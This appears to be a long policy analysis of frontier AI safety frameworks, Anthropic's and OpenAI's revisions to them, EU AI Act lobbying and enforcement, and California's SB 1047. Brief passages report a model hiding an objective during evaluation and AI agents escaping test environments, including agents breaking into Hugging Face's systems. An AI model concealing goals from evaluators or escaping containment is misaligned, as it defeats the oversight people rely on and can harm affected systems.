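A 2024 incident shows the weakness of requiring developers to publish their own safety policies and follow them. Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. If a law had made the policy binding, this might have been a violation, whereas a developer that had promised only to test its models "as appropriate" could not have been late. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may have been an improvement, but it also shows that a company can respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

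Precise promises carry a legal risk that vague ones do not. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised the compliance framework as weaker than the policy and lacking binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

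An external standard closes these gaps, but whoever writes it must know what to require. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. A legislature would know less, and might fix a test in law that new models made useless within a year. The European code compromises by requiring frameworks that meet specified criteria for managing risk. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

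*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third-party auditors check a developer's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They would need access to confidential records, staff and the internal workings of models. The paper describes four levels of assurance. Current audits reach the lowest level at best, and the two highest, at which an auditor could rely progressively less on the company's word, are not yet feasible.

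Even a well-equipped auditor could not confirm every safety claim by testing. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider a model that conceals a hidden objective during evaluation. Its answers would be identical to those of a model without one, so no number of behavioural tests could tell the two apart. Researchers have had some success in detecting deception from a model's internal activity, but the methods are immature and outside evaluators rarely get the access they would need. A legal standard covering this danger might therefore require proof that nobody can yet supply. The problem is smaller for claims about a particular ability, which a test can reveal.

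### Evidence on the safety-washing charge

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score companies on their 2023 promises to the White House. The average company earned about half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. These zeros mean the public could not tell whether most companies had kept that promise. They do not prove that security was poor, because a company with excellent protection that it never described would also score zero.

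Stelling and colleagues, writing for the non-profit SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
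|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. A company does not need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many described important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", so outsiders cannot predict what these companies would do.

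These scores have limits. SaferAI measured the companies against a model of good risk management that it had helped to develop, and companies in older industries had decades to develop their practices. It also scored whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether the company carries it out, so a developer could have a poor framework and careful engineers, or the reverse. The scores show that most frameworks would be a weak basis for holding a company to account, but accusing a company of safety-washing also requires evidence of what it does in practice.

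(Richard Ren and colleagues use the same word for something else in *Safetywashing* (2024). They found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Their subject is tests of models, not company promises.)

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's framework affected its conduct. Anthropic says that needing to meet its ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, which it put into use in May 2025. Some other companies then introduced similar filters. Anthropic is describing its own motives and might have built the filters anyway, but they are real safeguards that users encounter.

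The critics also gained evidence on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version required the company to be able to stop insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company first applied it.

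### How the companies loosened their promises

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

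The rationale for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model do less good once a similar model is available without them. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. If each developer only has to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one, a single reckless release can give the others a reason to weaken their safeguards.

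Anthropic's policy had long contained an exception of this sort. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The October 2024 version covered the much more ordinary case of a rival that had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that this made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

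Few people seem to have read the policy that way. Under the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

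Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It kept the existing ASL-3 protections but moved stronger ones, such as security against theft by hostile states, into the recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed only in limited circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic can still choose to pause at other times.

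Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. One company might also be unable to achieve the strongest security alone. The RAND Corporation had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.

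Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to convince others that the danger was real, but they mostly did not. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not establish that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models had appeared. If nobody can be sure that a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is a poor signal for other companies or a government to act on, and it would cause the same problem in a statute.

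Karnofsky, who had set out the deployment problem in 2022, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he expected the rewrite to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. His Magma scenario had relied on governments eventually holding every developer to such promises, which they had not done by 2026.

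Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments that the company itself found reasonable. He also thought it had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Anthropic removed an obligation from its safety policy shortly before it was likely to apply. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the danger of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only the more distant one, for a dramatic acceleration of research. Anthropic did not simply avoid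 the work, since it had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same issues.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They argue that an unkept promise to pause would have been worse, because Anthropic would either have fallen behind or used its exception and had a reason to understate the danger. The old policy also discouraged the company from announcing that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so could bring heavy costs or a pause. The November filing fits this argument. In it, Anthropic announced that it had met a major threshold, perhaps more candidly than it would have under the old policy, but by then the announcement no longer threatened to stop its work.

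They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering more transparency in return. They also thought that Anthropic, given its argument about competition, should have campaigned harder for regulation.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the postponement, and that he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January.

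The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

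Such a delay is better evidence of sincerity than a framework, because a company that did not care about safety would have little reason to accept one. But protection against theft also keeps Anthropic's methods from its competitors, and the company had joined the stock market that month, which gave it reasons to look responsible. In an exchange with Calvin in October, Amodei had listed other sacrifices, among them a delay to the Mythos model and strict filtering of biological content. Mowshowitz accepted that these were substantial, but thought that in several cases circumstances had left the company little choice.

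Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. It therefore suggests that Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that a published framework can restrain a company whose leaders do not. A law that only required Anthropic to follow its framework would probably not have caused the delay.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. This is meant to keep AI systems from speeding up their own development beyond human control. In the same essay, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If only one developer waited 90 days, it could lose its entire lead, which is a good argument for making every developer wait. It is also a reason to expect that a company's rules for itself will be weaker than its leaders think necessary.

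## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before any developer published a safety framework. The proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few and classed others, such as sorting job applicants or marking exams, as "high-risk", making them subject to strict duties on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Language models did not fit this scheme well because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. In 2022 national governments and members of the European Parliament began to discuss amendments to cover such general-purpose systems, and developers lobbied against some of the amendments.

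### OpenAI's requests in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. In September the company sent a seven-page White Paper to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the national governments. TIME magazine obtained the document through freedom of information requests and published it the following June with an article by Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Five weeks before publication, Altman had asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency.

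OpenAI mainly worried that the law would treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. One draft exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, but withdrew the exemption if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would encourage companies to avoid looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any developer that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

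The objection was sound, because a company that studies misuse will find reasons to expect it, and the draft would therefore have penalised research that regulators want. But OpenAI's replacement wording didn't assign anyone to check whether a company's measures were reasonable. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read the paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI made three other main requests, which the table compares with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

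| OpenAI's request | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Agreed, but with separate duties for the underlying models |
| Do not class realistic generated text, audio and video as high-risk, and rely on labelling rules | Agreed, with an added duty to mark generated content in a machine-readable form |
| Let developers make safety changes to a high-risk system without a new assessment | No special exemption, though changes planned in the first assessment do not need a new one |
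| Narrow the high-risk uses in education and employment | Mostly agreed, with an exemption for many systems that do not materially influence decisions |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME, "They got what they asked for," referring to OpenAI and the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. The adopted Act gave OpenAI a more mixed result. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, and *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), from the software trade group BSA and other industry associations, urged lawmakers to leave such systems out of the Act altogether. OpenAI's request for a conditional exemption was milder, and nobody can tell how much its White Paper contributed to the outcome.

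The White Paper described OpenAI's own precautions as evidence of safety but offered no test results. In March 2023 the company demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials and told them it could instruct the model to refuse to explain how to make dangerous substances. Researchers had already found ways around such refusals, as Perrigo points out, but officials do not see these workarounds in a company's own demonstration.

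OpenAI's requests in Brussels do not flatly contradict Altman's testimony in Washington, because the White Paper dealt with products already on sale, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, while Altman wanted licences for much more capable models. The combination still suited OpenAI, which would have faced light rules immediately and strict ones later. In May 2023 Altman said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the remark.

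### The dispute over binding duties

ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The Parliament responded in June 2023 by proposing duties for providers of the "foundation models" behind such products. OpenAI told TIME that it supported treating these models as a separate category.

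In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, also wanted the law to regulate products rather than models. One of its founding advisers, Cédric O, had been the French government's digital minister until 2022. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha. These governments may have listened to lobbyists or wanted European competitors to OpenAI, and the two motives are hard to separate.

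Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, blamed pressure from large technology companies and the countries' own industries. That month, the group's *Byte by byte* (2023) claimed that the large companies had largely succeeded in keeping requirements off foundation models. The claim was premature, because in December the Parliament and the governments agreed on binding duties after a final 36-hour negotiation.

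The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

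The Act's training-compute threshold for its strictest duties was a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had already passed it, while the models Mistral had published by then were far below it. Those duties therefore applied to OpenAI before they applied to Mistral, a new competitor, whereas critics of regulatory capture usually predict that regulation will favor established companies over new ones.

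But France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted. The Act stated the duties in general terms and left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) had warned that companies would have more chances to influence the rules after the negotiators reached agreement.

### How developers took part in the drafting

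The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code, starting in September 2024. They ran four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs but did not write the text.

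Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl focused on those workshops in their April 2025 investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half the total, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that these organisations did not receive the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

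By June, Nemitz and Oueslati were accusing the Commission of giving a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and sole access to the latest text.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. Other organisations did heavily outnumber the developers, but they did not have the same advantage in time with the chairs, which matters more in deciding the wording.

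Corporate Europe Observatory received no reply from the Commission or the AI Office before it published. The Commission's general position is clear from what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said when the final Code appeared in July. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes her describing it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and therefore suited to their needs, which she meant as a reason for developers to sign. The Act also supports some of what the AI Office did. It lets the Office invite developers to help draw up a code and gives civil society a supporting role, but it does not require the Office to withhold minutes from everyone else.

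Because the Code was voluntary, the companies could also threaten not to sign it, an advantage they would have kept even if everyone had been given equal speaking time. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the developers refused to sign, so the drafters had to concede enough to persuade them.

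The investigators also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to promote its AI assistant to French companies. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several developers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the Centre for European Policy Studies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners would take the matter to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The consultants mainly organised meetings and questions, but sources said that they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. That would have given them a chance to favour a client, although the investigators did not show that they had done so.

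### What the safety and security chapter requires

The Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. These developers write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. They then assess each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

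Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that describes its tests and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

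Two of these provisions closely resemble rules that companies had already written for themselves. The first requires signatories to divide each risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do, and to link those tiers to safeguards. At least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels had the same structure in 2023, when the company promised to define the next level before training a model that reached the one below.

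The second is a promise to stop developing, selling or using a model unless the signatory judges its systemic risk acceptable. This resembles the companies' Seoul promise and Anthropic's original policy. Anthropic dropped its own pledge in February 2026 but remained a signatory of the Code, which contains a similar one. This conflict is less serious because, under the Code, the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

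The resemblance is strong evidence that the drafters took this pattern from company frameworks, though older industries also use risk levels and stopping rules. The drafters asked for more than most companies had offered. For example, the Code requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risks and for checking that its controls work, while Stelling and colleagues found that the median company framework scored zero for having an executive risk officer.

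### What changed between drafts

The clearest sign of industry influence is that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" became an optional risk between the second draft (December 2024) and the third (March 2025). Google and Microsoft had both argued for this in identical words. Under the third draft, a developer had to consider the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two companies had coordinated their positions, but they may have copied a trade association's text. None of this proves that the lobbying caused the change.

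The copyright rules moved in the same direction, though the drafters later reversed part of the change.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional in most cases | Not one of the four named risks, but developers must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Data sets bought or obtained from others | Check for copyright problems | Make reasonable efforts to obtain information | No separate measure |
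| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Install proportionate safeguards and prohibit infringing uses |

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts reinterpreted and narrowed a law that the Parliament and governments had agreed on. They called this "dangerous" and "undemocratic", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Their complaint was strongest on fundamental rights, where the third draft let developers ignore harms that the Act mentions.

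The rules on catastrophic risks fared better. A non-profit worker who took part told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The final Code kept outside evaluation, with its exceptions, and the duty to assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already ran tests on these subjects, so keeping them added relatively little to their work, whereas copyright rules could have exposed the data used to train every model they sold.

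### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the European Commission announced the first signatories of the Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) counted about 26, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, none of them a large Chinese developer.

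Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025) reported that xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. The company therefore has to prove in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice is consistent with the drafting of the Code, during which copyright caused the most resistance.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal counts against the view that the Code served all large companies, since Meta had attended the developers' workshops and seen the drafters make concessions, yet still thought the disadvantages of signing outweighed the benefits.

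The charge is true in a narrower sense, because the Code suited developers that already had safety frameworks and wanted predictable treatment from the regulator. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI valued the Code enough to ask California to accept it as compliance with state rules. But any developer could sign on the same terms, so OpenAI and Google could not use the Code to shut Meta out. The Act also still binds Meta and other companies that have not signed.

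### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not impose fines under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

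The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers and had seen the requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine, so its answer is somewhat more credible than a voluntary statement.

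The Commission's tone sharpened after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what developers told it.

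In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. A group of scientific experts that includes Bengio was advising the Office. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it applies to models on the market and some of the models involved were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court accepts this reading, the Commission could act after an escape but would still have little power under the Act to inspect the tests beforehand.

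That month the Commission also published draft rules for its investigations. It normally has five years to impose a fine, but under the draft any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation would be able to see the Commission's file only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

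*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also covers an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories called on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations of the models and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the amount of computing power a company used.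 Developers calculate and report that figure, which determines whether a model meets the 10^25 threshold.

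## California's SB 1047

On 7 February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Biden's executive order had only required developers to file reports, but Wiener wanted them to take precautions before training a model and to be legally liable if they were careless. Both houses of the legislature passed an amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

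Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations among its opponents. The bill's drafts and the companies' letters are public, so readers can compare what one developer requested with what the legislature wrote.

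### The bill as introduced

The first draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It also covered any later model that performed about as well as such a model did in 2024. This second test would eventually have applied to small companies. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1.2 million to match four years later.

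Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability". The term covered the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered a model's ability to cause damage on that scale by acting on its own, if the same conduct would be a crime for a human.

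A developer that could not rule out these dangers could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy in its custody. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, similar to the companies' own safety frameworks, and specify tests that outsiders could repeat. It could not start training or release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. These duties applied even if no one had been hurt.

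A new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would write safety standards, review developers' yearly certificates of compliance and accredit outside auditors. The state Attorney General could sue for damages on behalf of people harmed, and for penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. A court could order a developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

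By June, legislators had limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which kept it from covering small developers as training became cheaper. They had also added yearly independent audits from 2028 and removed the exemption for developers that could rule out dangerous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argued that removing the exemption raised costs without improving safety.

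### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) sent its requests on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic opposed the bill as written and promised to support it only if the legislature made all of the company's proposed changes.

Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before harm. Under the July draft, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the state could seek large penalties from a developer that fell short even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its leaders had spent months on their own framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Officials who had never built a frontier model might easily require the wrong things.

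Anthropic proposed that each company write and publish its own protocol. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. It argued that the laptop's manufacturer is not liable because it cannot prevent the misuse, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse.

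This argument for leaving the details to companies relied largely on Anthropic's own experience. Anthropic told legislators that it had applied its framework to two major launches and found the burden reasonable, but it gave no cost figures, and nobody outside the company had checked the claim.

The table compares the requests with the final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

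| Anthropic's request | Final text | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Main penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, but court orders for any violation | The state could ask a court to stop a careless developer, but could rarely fine it before harm |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Agreed, and "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" | Courts could compare a developer's protocol with its competitors' |
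| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Agreed, but an existing state agency and a nine-member board took over some powers | State safety guidance would not bind developers, but rules for audits would be binding |
| Let the state agency only raise the compute threshold | The agency could move it in either direction | Models costing less than $100 million would stay exempt |
| Publish a redacted protocol | Agreed, with the full version available to the Attorney General | The public could read what each company promised |
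| Ask for less exact and repeatable tests | Partly agreed | Developers would record repeatable tests when they ran them, with no need to fix every detail before training |
| Let outsiders test a model before its safety assessment is complete | Agreed | Developers could bring in outside testers earlier |
| Remove criminal penalties for false certificates | Agreed | A senior officer would still sign a yearly statement |
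| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Removed the mention of deletion, with no mention of storage | Courts could choose any appropriate remedy |
| Treat a modified model as new if the changes cost $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | More companies that adapt expensive models would have duties of their own |
| Delete the rule on uniform prices | Agreed | Developers and cloud companies could keep offering different customers different prices |
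| Delete identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | Cloud companies would have to keep records on these customers |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Refused | Developers would have 72 hours |
| Protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Mostly refused | Staff could also report dangers that broke no law, and contractors kept their protection |
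| Drop the open-ended category of "other grave harms" | Refused | The state could act on comparable dangers that the bill did not list |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations | Refused, except where duties conflicted with a federal contract | Some government uses would remain covered |

In the February draft, court orders depended on harm but penalties did not. The final text reversed this, so a developer that never published its protocol would have faced a court order but no large penalty. This was arguably more lenient than Anthropic's own proposal.

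Other changes made the bill stricter. The July draft had required developers to give their protocols only to the Frontier Model Division, so requiring publication gave outsiders more information. The legislature also moved the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026, though the agency had until 2027 to write the rules for them. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations would now face penalties.

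The letter may not have caused every change that resembles its requests. For example, Anthropic asked for courts to consider the quality of a company's protocol, and the final text required them to consider whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. Wiener's February draft already contained those words in a list of points for juries to consider, so the legislators may have reused their own language.

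Others may have made the same requests as Anthropic. OpenAI opposed the bill but also had opportunities to shape it, since it thanked Wiener for his staff's engagement over several months (OpenAI, 2024). Before writing its letter, Anthropic may have known from private conversations which changes Wiener would accept. Its unsuccessful requests are equally hard to interpret, because a company can ask for more than it expects to get.

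Wiener's own statements are better evidence of Anthropic's influence. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), he said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports him saying that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Anthropic therefore had some influence, but these statements don't show which clauses it changed or whether the changes harmed the public.

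### Anthropic's letter to the governor

On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's preferred version. Anthropic (2024) believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but was not certain.

Amodei valued the requirement that companies be honest about their protocols, because nothing prevented them from making misleading claims about their tests. He acknowledged that publication alone would let a company declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. The bill's liability rules would give such a company a stronger reason to improve its practices. He remained worried about how the state would regulate audits and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

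He wrote that work with biological and cybersecurity experts suggested that serious misuse could be perhaps as little as one to three years away, but he included no test results. He would have preferred federal rules in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

### The case against the bill

OpenAI sent Wiener its letter opposing the bill on the same day. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological and nuclear dangers are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He said state regulators would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

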